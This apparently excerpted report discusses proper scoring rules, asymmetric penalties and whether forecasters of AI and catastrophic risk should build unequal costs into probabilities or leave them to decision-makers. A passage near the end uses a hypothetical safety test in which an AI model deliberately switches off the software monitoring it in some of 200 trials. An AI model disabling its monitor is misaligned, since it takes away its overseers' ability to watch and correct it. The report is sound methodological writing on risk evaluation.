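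*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) studies proper scores with an added penalty for pointing to the wrong outcome. It presents as plausible, but unproven, the conjecture that these scores would stay proper with a separate penalty for each true outcome. With two outcomes, whether they do depends on the reported probability at which the penalties switch. Suppose a forecaster loses 99 points for reporting less than 50% when a disaster follows and 1 point for reporting more than 50% when none does. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects to lose 9.9 points by reporting 10% but only 0.9 by reporting 51%. If the penalties switch at 1% instead, the honest report has the smaller expected penalty.

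### A score as an audience of decision-makers

The score with a single step is the table of decision costs from the start of this report, rescaled so that a false alarm costs θ, a miss costs 1 − θ, and the action threshold is θ. It measures how well one user would do by following the forecast. Every proper score is a weighted mixture of these single-step scores, a theorem that Buja and colleagues trace to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), Savage (1971) and Schervish (1989). An evaluator who chooses a proper score is therefore choosing how much weight to give hypothetical users with different cost ratios.

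The function m from the previous section gives the weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights every threshold between 0% and 100% equally, so only 1% of its weight falls on users who consider a miss more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Levinstein describes the connection in the other direction, from decisions to scoring rules. Averaging the practical losses someone could suffer by acting on a belief, over the decisions they might face, produces a proper scoring rule for that belief.

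A dishonest report harms only the users whose thresholds lie between the forecaster's belief and the report. If a forecaster believes 1% but reports 10%, users with thresholds between 1% and 10% take precautions they should have skipped. Users with thresholds of 0.5% or 30% act as they would have anyway. The expected penalty for misreporting is the sum of the misled users' losses, so it depends on how many users have thresholds in that range.

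Buja and colleagues recommend "tailoring" a score by concentrating its weight around the threshold that matters, but too much concentration leaves other probabilities almost ungraded. For a cost ratio of 99, the asymmetric score in the table above gives a penalty of 99(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ when the harm occurs and 1 − (1 − r)⁹⁹(1 + 99r) when it doesn't. If nothing happens, a report of 10% receives a penalty of 0.9997 out of a maximum of 1, so reporting 50% instead would add almost nothing. If an evaluator later used the forecasts for a decision with a threshold of 30%, forecasters would have had almost no reason to be accurate around that threshold.

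### Comparing forecasters across thresholds

Because different users have different thresholds, two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI model releases, 10 cause serious harm. Anna gives every release a 1% risk. Ben gives 5% to 100 releases, including 5 of the harmful ones, and 0.01% to the other 900, including the remaining 5. Ben can distinguish harmful releases from safe ones somewhat, but he is much too confident about the ones he considers safe.

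| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to a user with a 0.2% threshold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Total cost to a user with a 2% threshold | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Total Brier score | 9.90 | 9.75 |
| Total logarithmic score | 56.0 | 66.0 |

The user with a 0.2% threshold thinks a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm. This user does better with Anna, because her forecasts lead to precautions every time, while Ben's lead to five misses. The user with a 2% threshold does better with Ben. Ben gets the better Brier score and Anna gets the better logarithmic score, though both scoring rules are proper and neither ranking is wrong.

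*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) suggests plotting each forecaster's average cost against the threshold, in what it calls a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between scores. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which users each forecaster suits. Anna's and Ben's curves cross at a threshold of about 0.56%, or a cost ratio of 179. The paper also shows that an evaluator can check the whole curve by comparing only a finite number of thresholds.

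An evaluator who needs a single number and knows roughly which thresholds matter can use a bounded version of the Brier score, which Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*. To focus on thresholds between 1% and 10%, the evaluator raises every report below 1% to 1%, lowers every report above 10% to 10%, and calculates the Brier score as usual. The evaluator then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. The result is proportional to the average cost for users whose thresholds are spread evenly over that range. Flores and colleagues give a similar formula for the logarithmic score.

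Their proposal answers an objection from medicine. Critics had argued that the Brier score cannot show whether a cancer test is useful, because it averages over all thresholds, while doctors deciding on a biopsy care only about a narrow range, perhaps 5% to 20%. When Flores and colleagues repeated the critics' analysis with the bounded score, its rankings closely matched those of the critics' preferred measure at a 5% threshold. Machine learning researchers usually use a cruder measure than either. Flores and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, which amounts to a single threshold of 50% and equal costs for both errors. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the logarithmic score.

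A bounded score suits AI risk because people find it easier to agree on a range of cost ratios than on one value. Flores and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. Blackstone's maxim implies that punishing an innocent person is 10 times as bad as freeing a guilty one, Benjamin Franklin put the ratio at 100, and the median in a survey of US law students was 5. Committees that disagreed this much about AI could still score forecasters over thresholds from 1% to 17%, which cover all three ratios, and honest reporting would remain optimal. However, forecasters would have no incentive to distinguish 20% from 90%, so this range would be a poor choice if anyone needed that information.

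### Does the logarithmic score favour caution?

People often recommend the logarithmic score for serious risks because it penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who reports 0% before a disaster receives an infinite penalty, compared with a Brier penalty of only 1. Flores and colleagues call the logarithmic score more sensitive to tail risks and say this may be desirable when one type of error is much worse than the other. It is less clear that the score encourages caution about moderately small probabilities. The table shows the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for misreporting a true risk of 1%.

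| Report | Error | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ten times too low | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1.9% | Too high by the same 0.9 points | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 10% | Ten times too high | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

Suppose the true probability is 1%. For errors that are equal in percentage points, the logarithmic score favours caution, since it penalizes a report of 0.1% about five times as heavily as a report of 1.9%. But people usually compare small risks by ratios, and the logarithmic score penalizes a tenfold overestimate five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. The Brier score penalizes the tenfold overestimate 100 times as heavily as the underestimate.

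This is because a report of 10% misleads every imaginary user with a threshold between 1% and 10%. That band is ten times as wide as the one between 0.1% and 1%, and users in it lose about ten times as much on average as users in the lower band. Under the Brier score, these two factors multiply to 100. The logarithmic score gives the two bands nearly equal total weight, which removes most of the factor due to width but not the one due to average loss. It also gives as much weight to thresholds near 100% as to those near 0%, so it doesn't put special weight on missed disasters.

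Only reports very close to zero reverse the ranking. If a risk is really 1%, a forecaster would have to report about 0.0003%, or one in 340,000, to expect as large a logarithmic penalty as someone who reports 10%. People disagree about whether a score should punish such reports without limit. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) summarize both sides in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. Supporters say infinite penalties make forecasters consider every possibility carefully, while opponents say forecasters then have to assign tiny and fairly arbitrary probabilities just to avoid the penalties.

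The incentive for honesty can be weak. If an evaluator pays a forecaster $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3% but reports 2% loses an expected three cents. A proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score, but the advantage may be too small to outweigh a strong wish to influence policy.

An evaluator who wants to penalize underestimates more than overestimates can choose a different weight function. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) constructs a family of weight functions that all produce proper scores. The weight at a threshold t is (t + ε) raised to the power −α, where the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite for an estimate of zero. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives squared error, and α = 1 closely resembles the logarithmic score at low probabilities. At α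 = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor receive the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high, which reverses the ratio under the logarithmic score.

Parulekar and Liu tested the family by scoring methods that estimate how often a small language model will produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and were known because earlier researchers had run the models on more than four billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method had little overall bias, while the strongest competitor tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their method scored better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third when α = 1.5, but the competitor scored better when α = 2.

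Neither score gave anyone a reason to misreport. The ranking changed because both methods made errors, and the evaluator's choice of α determined which errors counted more. Parulekar and Liu conclude that cautious auditors of catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates, and that users worried about too many false alarms might prefer Parulekar and Liu's method. Unequal penalties can therefore influence whose forecasts people use, even under a proper score. A panel that selects its members with such a score may end up with people who overestimate risks, though each reports honestly.

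### Asymmetric penalties for whole distributions

Many AI forecasts are probability distributions over dates or amounts of damage. Common proper scores for such forecasts already penalize some errors more than others, as Buchweitz and colleagues prove for several scores, including the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast of when AGI will arrive, the logarithmic score depends on the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date. The CRPS adds up, over all dates, the Brier score for the forecast that AGI will have arrived by that date.

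The lognormal timeline from the previous section, with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, illustrates their result. Suppose this timeline is correct, and two forecasters get the median right but the spread wrong. The CRPS figures here apply to the logarithm of the waiting time.

| Reported spread | Extra logarithmic penalty | Extra CRPS penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, half the true spread | 0.81 | 0.037 |
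| 1.6, twice the true spread | 0.32 | 0.073 |

According to Buchweitz and colleagues, the CRPS always penalises overconfidence less than excess uncertainty when the error is one of scale. The logarithmic score tends to do the opposite, though the direction depends on the type of distribution. When the error is one of location, meaning the whole distribution is too early or too late, the CRPS penalises both directions equally. The logarithmic score does too if the distribution is symmetric, but it can penalise one direction more if the distribution is skewed.

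The choice of score changed the rankings when Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in US states. One team rose from sixth under the logarithmic score to second under the CRPS, while another fell from fourth to eighth. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the logarithmic score, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. An evaluator of AI timelines who chose between these scores out of habit would unintentionally favour either wide or narrow forecasts.

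Buchweitz and colleagues also question whether proper scores always encourage honesty, since a forecaster who might be wrong can gain by hedging. Suppose the data point to a spread of 0.8, but the forecaster suspects that the future will differ from the past and that the right figure is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. If they must choose one lognormal distribution, their best spread under the logarithmic score is about 1.17. Reporting 1.17 instead of 0.8 is hardly dishonest, because it is also the overall spread of a forecast that gives each possibility equal weight. A forecaster whose stated distribution already includes all their doubts has no reason to hedge. The problem is more serious for a statistical model that cannot represent such doubts.

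Evaluators can also add an asymmetry on purpose. If they care most about an early arrival of AGI, they can give dates before 2035 more weight in the CRPS, which remains proper because each date contributes its own proper score. Multiplying the logarithmic score by a larger number whenever AGI arrives early would make it improper, for the same reason that multiplying the penalty for a miss does. Economists have also studied the general problem, including Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023) in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*.

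### Forecasters who dislike risk

All of these results assume that the forecaster values each extra point or dollar equally and so wants the best expected score. Many people prefer a smaller, more certain reward. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays $75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer the certain $75 to the honest report.

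For small probabilities, this looks just like caution about the harm. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with a utility function of −exp(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Under the payment scheme above, the best report then satisfies

r / (1 − r) = [q / (1 − q)] × exp(100θ(1 − 2r))

The forecaster multiplies the odds by a factor, as they would if misses carried extra weight, but here the factor depends on the report. With θ = 0.01, a person would accept a certain $38 instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing. If this person believes a risk is 1%, their best report is about 2.5%. They may not care at all about AI disasters, and they exaggerate only because a higher report reduces how much of their payment they lose if one occurs. An observer who saw the 2.5% could not tell whether the forecaster was protecting their payment or trying to make officials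 more careful.

If the evaluator knows θ, they can set the payments so that the forecaster's utility, rather than the money, follows a proper score. Liu and Saona describe every rule that achieves this. But people differ in their attitudes to risk, and an evaluator rarely knows them. Liu and Saona prove that if payments depend only on the report and the outcome, a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can pay at most two different amounts for reports strictly between 0% and 100%, a higher one if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't. From such a rule, the evaluator learns only whether the forecaster considers the event more or less likely than not. For a catastrophe that nearly everyone puts below 50%, the evaluator couldn't tell a forecaster who believes 0.1% from one who believes 10%.

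Lotteries avoid this limit, as Liu and Saona note, citing Lambert (2011). The evaluator offers a fixed prize of $100 and uses the score to set the chance of winning it, for example 1 minus the Brier score. The analyst who believes the probability is 75% then has an 81.25% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 75% chance by reporting 50%. Since the only possible results are $100 and nothing, an analyst who dislikes risk has no reason to prefer the lower chance. The method still requires forecasters to treat a chance of a chance as a single probability, and to care more about the prize than about what officials do with the forecast.

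## Should unequal costs enter the forecast or only the decision?

Some people who forecast catastrophes care more about preventing them than about any score or prize. If missing a disaster is far worse than raising a false alarm, they may see no point in reporting a probability too low to make officials prepare. Others think that raising a probability for this reason is campaigning rather than forecasting. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which proposes forecasting tournaments about existential risks, describes the first view but takes the second.

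### The case for building costs in

Humanity can recover from an unnecessary precaution but not from extinction. Karger and colleagues describe scholars who conclude that underestimating an existential risk is much worse than overestimating it, and that scoring rules should reflect the difference. On this view, a forecaster's honest report of a low probability would be little comfort after a catastrophe that better preparation could have prevented.

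Officials may also ignore small probabilities. Karger and colleagues discuss a possible "noticeability threshold", such as 1%, below which policymakers would not heed a risk to a billion lives. A 0.9% chance of a billion deaths amounts to nine million expected deaths, so ignoring it could be a terrible mistake. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, so an official should act at 0.1% but ignores everything below 1%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the official will ignore risks between 0.1% and 1% that warrant action. If the forecaster instead shades the forecast by multiplying the odds by about 10, a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of 1%, and the official acts exactly when they should.

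People who expect a catastrophe within a few years also have less reason to protect their long-term reputation. Karger and colleagues predict that those who see existential threats as imminent will be the most willing to overestimate them, to insist that the overestimates are sincere and to support scoring rules that penalize misses more. This would be hard to test, because people who think a risk is imminent may also sincerely believe it is high, so high estimates alone wouldn't show that anyone had deliberately inflated them.

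### Judging forecasts by their users' losses

Economists bring costs in for a different reason. The survey *Economic Forecasting* holds that one can understand the value of forecasts only in relation to the decisions they guide. Granger gives everyday examples of errors whose costs depend on their direction, such as arriving ten minutes early or late for a flight, or booking a lecture room with 20 seats too many or too few.

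In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), Granger and Pesaran propose judging forecasts by their average realized value to the decision-maker. The evaluator works out which action the decision-maker would take on each forecast, then averages the resulting gains or losses once the outcomes are known. For example, a company might delay a model's release whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. Replacing a forecast of 3% with a more accurate one of 30% would have no value to this company because it would delay either way, but replacing 0.5% with a more accurate 3% would lead it to delay and could be very valuable. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), Granger and Pesaran note that meteorologists use decision theory to evaluate forecasts, but that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention it.

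Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, study how a loss function follows from the user's preferences. They show that squared error implies very restrictive and rather unrealistic preferences, and they propose "location-dependent" loss functions, in which the loss from an error can also vary with the level of the outcome. For example, a government might struggle more with damage $10 billion above the forecast if the total was $200 billion than if it was $20 billion, but squared error assigns the same loss to both.

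The economists' argument justifies adjusting a point forecast for a user who needs a single number, but it doesn't support adjusting a probability for unequal costs. In Granger and Pesaran's approach, the forecaster states a probability, and the evaluator uses the user's costs only to work out the action and its consequences. Suppose the company's cost ratio is 99 and a false alarm costs 1 unit. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% but reports 5% causes a delay with an expected cost of 0.995 units. Reporting 0.5% leads to a release with an expected cost of 0.495 units, so the honest report earns the better expected score.

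### Applying the costs afterwards

Karger and colleagues want unequal costs to enter after a tournament gives policymakers unbiased forecasts but before they set priorities. They think modified scoring rules would confuse and exasperate forecasters. If policymakers ignore risks below 1%, they think researchers should educate them rather than distort the forecasts, which would be a "dangerously credibility-corrosive game." Proper scoring rules help maintain what Karger and colleagues call a firewall between accuracy and advocacy.

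Shading a forecast works only while officials don't suspect it. Suppose an official learns that some groups multiply their odds by 10, and starts dividing everyone's odds by 10 to compensate. The official then reads an honest forecast of 5% as about 0.5% and ignores it, while groups that shade have to multiply by 100 to get the same effect as before. This also weakens the argument that reputation hardly matters when a catastrophe is close, because even an urgent warning works only if officials believe it. Trust would be especially hard to rebuild in this field, because nobody can show a track record of correctly predicting human extinction.

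Separating forecasts from values also helps people find out what they disagree about. In the proposed tournaments, teams would estimate how much each policy reduces a risk, which is the probability of the harm without the policy minus the probability with it. One team might think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, and so favour policies already in place, while another might weigh both errors equally. Karger and colleagues suggest checking for consistency. For example, an organizer could describe a $10 billion-a-year asteroid-monitoring system either as existing policy or as one option among many. If a team's estimate of the risk reduction changes with the description, its values have probably affected its estimate. If only its recommendation changes, people with other values can still use the estimate.

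A budget can then change the decision without changing the forecast. In another of their examples, a $1 million policy reduces a risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and a $1 billion policy by 5%. The cheapest policy gives the largest reduction per dollar, but a government with up to $100 million to spend on one policy should choose the second. If the forecasters had inflated the estimated reduction for their preferred policy, neither comparison would be reliable.

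Karger and colleagues accept that policy rankings will always mix facts with values to some extent. Separating the two also requires usable probabilities for extreme events. A 2013 collaboration between Tetlock and the risk theorist Nassim Taleb broke down partly because they disagreed about whether institutions could manage without such probabilities.

### Proper scores can be asymmetric

According to Karger and colleagues, forecasting researchers take it as axiomatic that tournaments should use proper scoring rules, which reward honest reports "and treat errors of under- and over-estimation symmetrically." The claim about symmetry is mistaken, because a proper score can penalize misses more heavily than false alarms.

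The logarithmic score, which Karger and colleagues recommend for existential risks, penalizes an underestimate of a small risk more than an overestimate that is wrong by the same number of percentage points. They prefer this score partly because its incentives fit the priorities for avoiding mistakes about existential risk, so their choice already involves a judgement about which mistakes matter most.

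An evaluator could choose a skewed proper rule, an option left out when the dispute is presented as a choice between neutral proper rules and skewed improper ones. Such a rule would still keep unequal costs out of the forecast, because that depends on the rule being proper, not symmetric. It will still disappoint anyone who wants to show officials a higher probability. It may also be harder to understand than the Brier score, though forecasters would still be advised to report what they believe.

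### One forecast for many users

A published forecast reaches people whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and Loss Functions*, argued that it is impractical to fit a forecasting model with the same loss function used to evaluate it, because any single forecast has a variety of uses. They also argued that there was little evidence that doing so would change which methods performed best. However, if the forecaster supplies a whole probability distribution, each user can apply their own loss function to it.

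Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) prove in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that if a forecast distribution matches the process that generates the outcomes, the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast also has the lowest expected loss in reality. This holds for every user, whatever their loss function, so no other forecast based on the same information can serve any of them better. Granger presents a similar theorem for point forecasts. Under every cost function, someone who derives point forecasts from the true distribution does at least as well on average as someone who uses an approximation.

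A shaded probability doesn't have this advantage. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 1% and, with a cost ratio of 99 in mind, reports 50%. The table shows what happens when people with other cost ratios apply their own thresholds to the reported 50%. A false alarm costs each of them 1 unit.

| User's cost ratio | Action threshold | Best action if the risk is 1% | Action after a report of 50% | Extra expected cost |
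|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Wait | Act | 0.95 |
| 19 | 5% | Wait | Act | 0.80 |
| 49 | 2% | Wait | Act | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.1% | Act | Act | 0 |

The first three users pay more for precautions than they can expect to save. The report would work as intended only for a user with a cost ratio of 99 who knew to act at 50% instead of the usual 1%.

The theorem is less helpful when the forecast is wrong, as any forecast of AI risk will be to some degree. Granger points out that it doesn't show how much users gain from having the true distribution instead of an approximation. Diebold and colleagues also prove that no score can rank incorrect forecasts to suit every user. They compare this to Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into a single social ranking.

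In their example, the outcome follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster gives the correct mean but a standard deviation of 2, while another gives the correct standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who needs the average outcome does better with the first forecaster. A user who needs the average of the squared outcome does better with the second, because the true value is 1 and the second forecast implies 2, while the first implies 4.

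An honest but inaccurate forecast can lead to a worse decision than one adjusted for unequal costs. If a forecaster believes the risk is 0.5% and it is really 2%, multiplying the odds by 10 would lead a user with a 1% threshold to the right action. But the forecaster doesn't know the real risk is 2%. If they have evidence that their estimates tend to be too low, they should raise their own estimate, which would also help users with other thresholds.

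Since no ranking of forecasts suits everyone, Diebold and colleagues recommend checking forecasts without choosing a loss function. If a series of forecast distributions is correct, about a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the median, and so on, with no pattern over time. If the outcomes don't behave like this, a different forecast could serve at least some users better.

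### Counting the same costs twice

If a forecaster shades a probability and the decision-maker then applies a cautious threshold, the same costs count twice. Suppose a miss costs a company 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the company delays a release whenever the stated probability of harm exceeds 1%. Its forecaster has the same costs in mind and multiplies the odds by 99 before reporting. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, so a forecaster who believes the probability is q will trigger a delay when

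99 × q / (1 − q) > 1 / 99

Dividing both sides by 99 gives q / (1 − q) > 1 / 9,801, so q is above about 0.01%. The company now behaves as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, although nobody involved thinks so.

| Forecaster's belief | Shaded report | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of release | Better action | Company's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 1.000 | 0.005 | Release | Release |
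| 0.05% | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.050 | Release | Delay |
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.995 | 0.495 | Release | Delay |
| 2% | 67% | 0.980 | 1.980 | Delay | Delay |

At a belief of 0.05%, delaying costs about 20 times as much as releasing, on average. If the company delayed 10,000 such releases, it could expect 9,995 of the delays to be unnecessary. The other five or so would prevent misses that together cost as much as 495 delays.

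This can happen even if everyone is trying to be careful. The forecaster may fear that managers will dismiss a small number, while the managers assume the number is neutral and add their own caution. Modest adjustments also multiply, so if an engineer, a forecaster and a manager each triple the odds as a safety margin, the final odds are 27 times too high. With a 1% threshold, the company would then delay whenever the original probability was above about 0.04%.

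The same mistake can happen with dates. On the lognormal timeline from earlier sections, with its median of 10 years, a government that loses four times as much for each year it is late as for each year it is early should plan for the 20th percentile, 5.1 years from now. If the forecaster reports 5.1 years to account for those losses, the government might take it for the median, assume the same log standard deviation and move to the 20th percentile again. It would then plan for AGI in 2.6 years, though the forecaster gives less than a 5% chance of AGI by then. That date would be right only if the government lost about 21 times as much for each year it was late as for each year it was early.

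### When cost-weighted training backfires

Engineers face a similar choice when they train AI models to estimate probabilities. They can build unequal costs into the training or apply them afterwards to the model's output. Autor and colleagues compared the two approaches on two standard tasks in 2025 and found that applying the costs afterwards worked better, even though training with them could have helped the model learn more about the cases that matter most.

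The first task was to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays. Autor and colleagues trained a 121-layer neural network on part of a set of 91,324 images, each labeled with one disease or with no finding. For the second task, they used a vision transformer, an image model similar in basic design to language models, to sort pictures from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. In each experiment they chose one category to emphasize, such as pneumonia, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other.

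Weighted training used these weights while the model learned. Ex post weighting trained the model with equal weights, then multiplied its probability for the chosen category by 99 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The researchers trained each version five times and tested both on new images using the 99-to-1 loss, the same loss that weighted training minimizes. A lower loss is better.

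| Emphasized category | Average loss, weighted training | Average loss, ex post weighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

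For every category except infiltration, the worst run with ex post weighting beat the best run with weighted training. The final classifications improved less than the probabilities did. Their average value, on a measure that also gave the chosen category 99 times the weight, rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for pneumothorax, and less than 1% for cats and maple trees. It did not change for the other two diseases.

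Leaving the costs out altogether was worse than either method. Autor and colleagues tested the equally weighted pneumonia model without adjusting its output, and it did worse than the model with weighted training. Supporters of building costs into forecasts could fairly cite this result, because keeping costs out of the forecast fails if nobody applies them to the decision. For example, an official with a cost ratio of 99 might hear an honest forecast of 10% and do nothing because the harm is unlikely. A report shaded to 92% would have led the official to the better decision, which was to act.

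Autor and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between learning how likely each category is and choosing what to report. Weighting gives the model the right incentive for choosing a report but can weaken its incentive to learn the probabilities. If one of two categories has a weight of 99, the best report for that category is 92% when the evidence points to a probability of 10%, and 99% when it points to 50%. Because the best report barely changes, training gives the model little reward for learning which probability is correct.

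Unequal weights can greatly reduce the incentive for further learning. Suppose a model gives each X-ray in a group a probability of 50%, and further learning would let it split the group into equal halves with probabilities of 10% and 90%. With equal weights, this would reduce its expected logarithmic penalty by 0.37. With 99-to-1 weights that have the same average, the reduction would be only 0.017, about a twentieth as much. But at low probabilities the effect can reverse, as Autor and colleagues also note. Splitting a group with a probability of 1% into equal halves with probabilities of 0.1% and 1.9% would reduce the penalty by 0.0050 with equal weights and by 0.0057 with 99-to-1 weights.

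Turning the weighted score into a proper one would not restore the incentive to learn. The evaluator could ask for an honest probability and apply the shading formula before grading it, so that a report of 1% received the penalties for 50%. Forecasters would then minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly, but the expected penalty for each belief would be the same as before, so learning more would reduce it by the same amount as before. A skewed proper rule can therefore reward honest reports and still give forecasters too little reason to investigate some questions.

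The experiments measured performance but not incentives, so other explanations are possible. Pneumonia accounts for about 0.3% of the training images, but a weight of 99 gives it roughly 23% of the total weight. At most a few hundred images could therefore have had a large and erratic influence on the model. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that equal weights produce more precise estimates. They reject it mainly because the equally weighted model did worse when they left its output unadjusted. This isn't decisive, because a model with precise estimates can still score badly on a weighted loss without that adjustment.

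### From image classifiers to human forecasters

The X-ray and CIFAR models sorted images into several categories, whereas many questions about AI risk have only two possible answers. The effect seems to be smaller when there are only two. Autor and colleagues cite earlier work, by three of the same researchers, on models that classified X-rays only by whether they showed pneumonia. The differences in that work were statistically significant but economically small.

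Including the costs in the forecast can also help. The econometrics paper *Predicting Binary Outcomes* develops a method for making yes-or-no decisions that, in numerical tests, classified better than standard logit models in practically relevant situations. A simple model may not fit every range of probabilities well, so it can help to fit the range around the action threshold more closely. Although the X-ray results show that including the costs earlier doesn't always help, they therefore don't show that it always hurts.

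People also learn for different reasons than models do. If a weighted score gives human forecasters too little reward for research, the evaluator can offer larger prizes. Autor and colleagues explain that this wouldn't work for a model, because engineers would offset a larger loss by changing the learning rate, which controls how far the model adjusts at each step. A person can also research a question thoroughly and shade only the reported forecast, which would mislead the audience but wouldn't necessarily make the person learn less. The incentive to learn shrinks most under weighting when the probability is middling, but most experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe are far lower.

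The practical advantage of adjusting afterwards carries over better to human forecasts. If a hospital decided that a missed case of pneumonia was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, it could keep the equally weighted model and change only the final adjustment. Engineers can often do something similar with a weighted model, because they know the exact weights and can convert its output back into ordinary probabilities. A person who shades by instinct may not know what weight they used. An organization that expects its costs to change therefore has more reason to collect unshaded probabilities from people than from models.

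## Can forecasters keep costs out of their probabilities?

Advice to keep costs out of a probability is useful only if forecasters can follow it. Some philosophers argue that they can't, because anyone who estimates a probability must decide when the evidence is good enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Psychologists have raised the more practical concern that people may judge an event more likely simply because it would be terrible. Recent experiments suggest that some language models also change their probabilities when they have to make a decision.

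### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the philosophical argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

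If all three are true, scientists have to make ethical judgements to do science. Rudner thought this was a much stronger argument than the usual ones, such as that scientists choose their research topics according to their values. His opponents could reply to that last argument that scientists choose a topic before the science starts.

In one of his examples, people would demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

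AI companies face a similar question when they decide which incidents count as evidence of a dangerous capability. Suppose a company tests a new model on 200 tasks to see whether it will deliberately switch off the software that monitors it. The model clearly does so in 4 tests. In 12 others, the software stops running while the model is deleting old files, and the reviewers can't tell whether this was deliberate. The rate is 2% if they count only the clear cases and 8% if they count all 16. If the company's action threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 19, the reviewers' choice determines whether it takes precautions. By Rudner's argument, they can't make that choice without considering which mistake would be worse.

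### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on those probabilities.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Using the stricter standard for both doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead gives them both the same probability, each can use it to make the right decision.

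The reviewers in the AI example could follow Jeffrey by giving each unclear test a probability of being deliberate. If they give each one 25%, the expected number of deliberate shutdowns is 4 + 12 × 0.25 = 7, or 3.5% of the tests. The table leaves out the uncertainty from running only 200 tests.

| Treatment of the 12 unclear tests | Estimated rate | User with a 1% threshold | User with a 5% threshold | User with a 10% threshold |
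|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | 2% | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Give each a 25% probability | 3.5% | Act | Wait | Wait |
| Count all | 8% | Act | Act | Wait |

Counting all 12 to be cautious more than doubles the estimate. A company that then applied its own cautious threshold would count the same costs twice.

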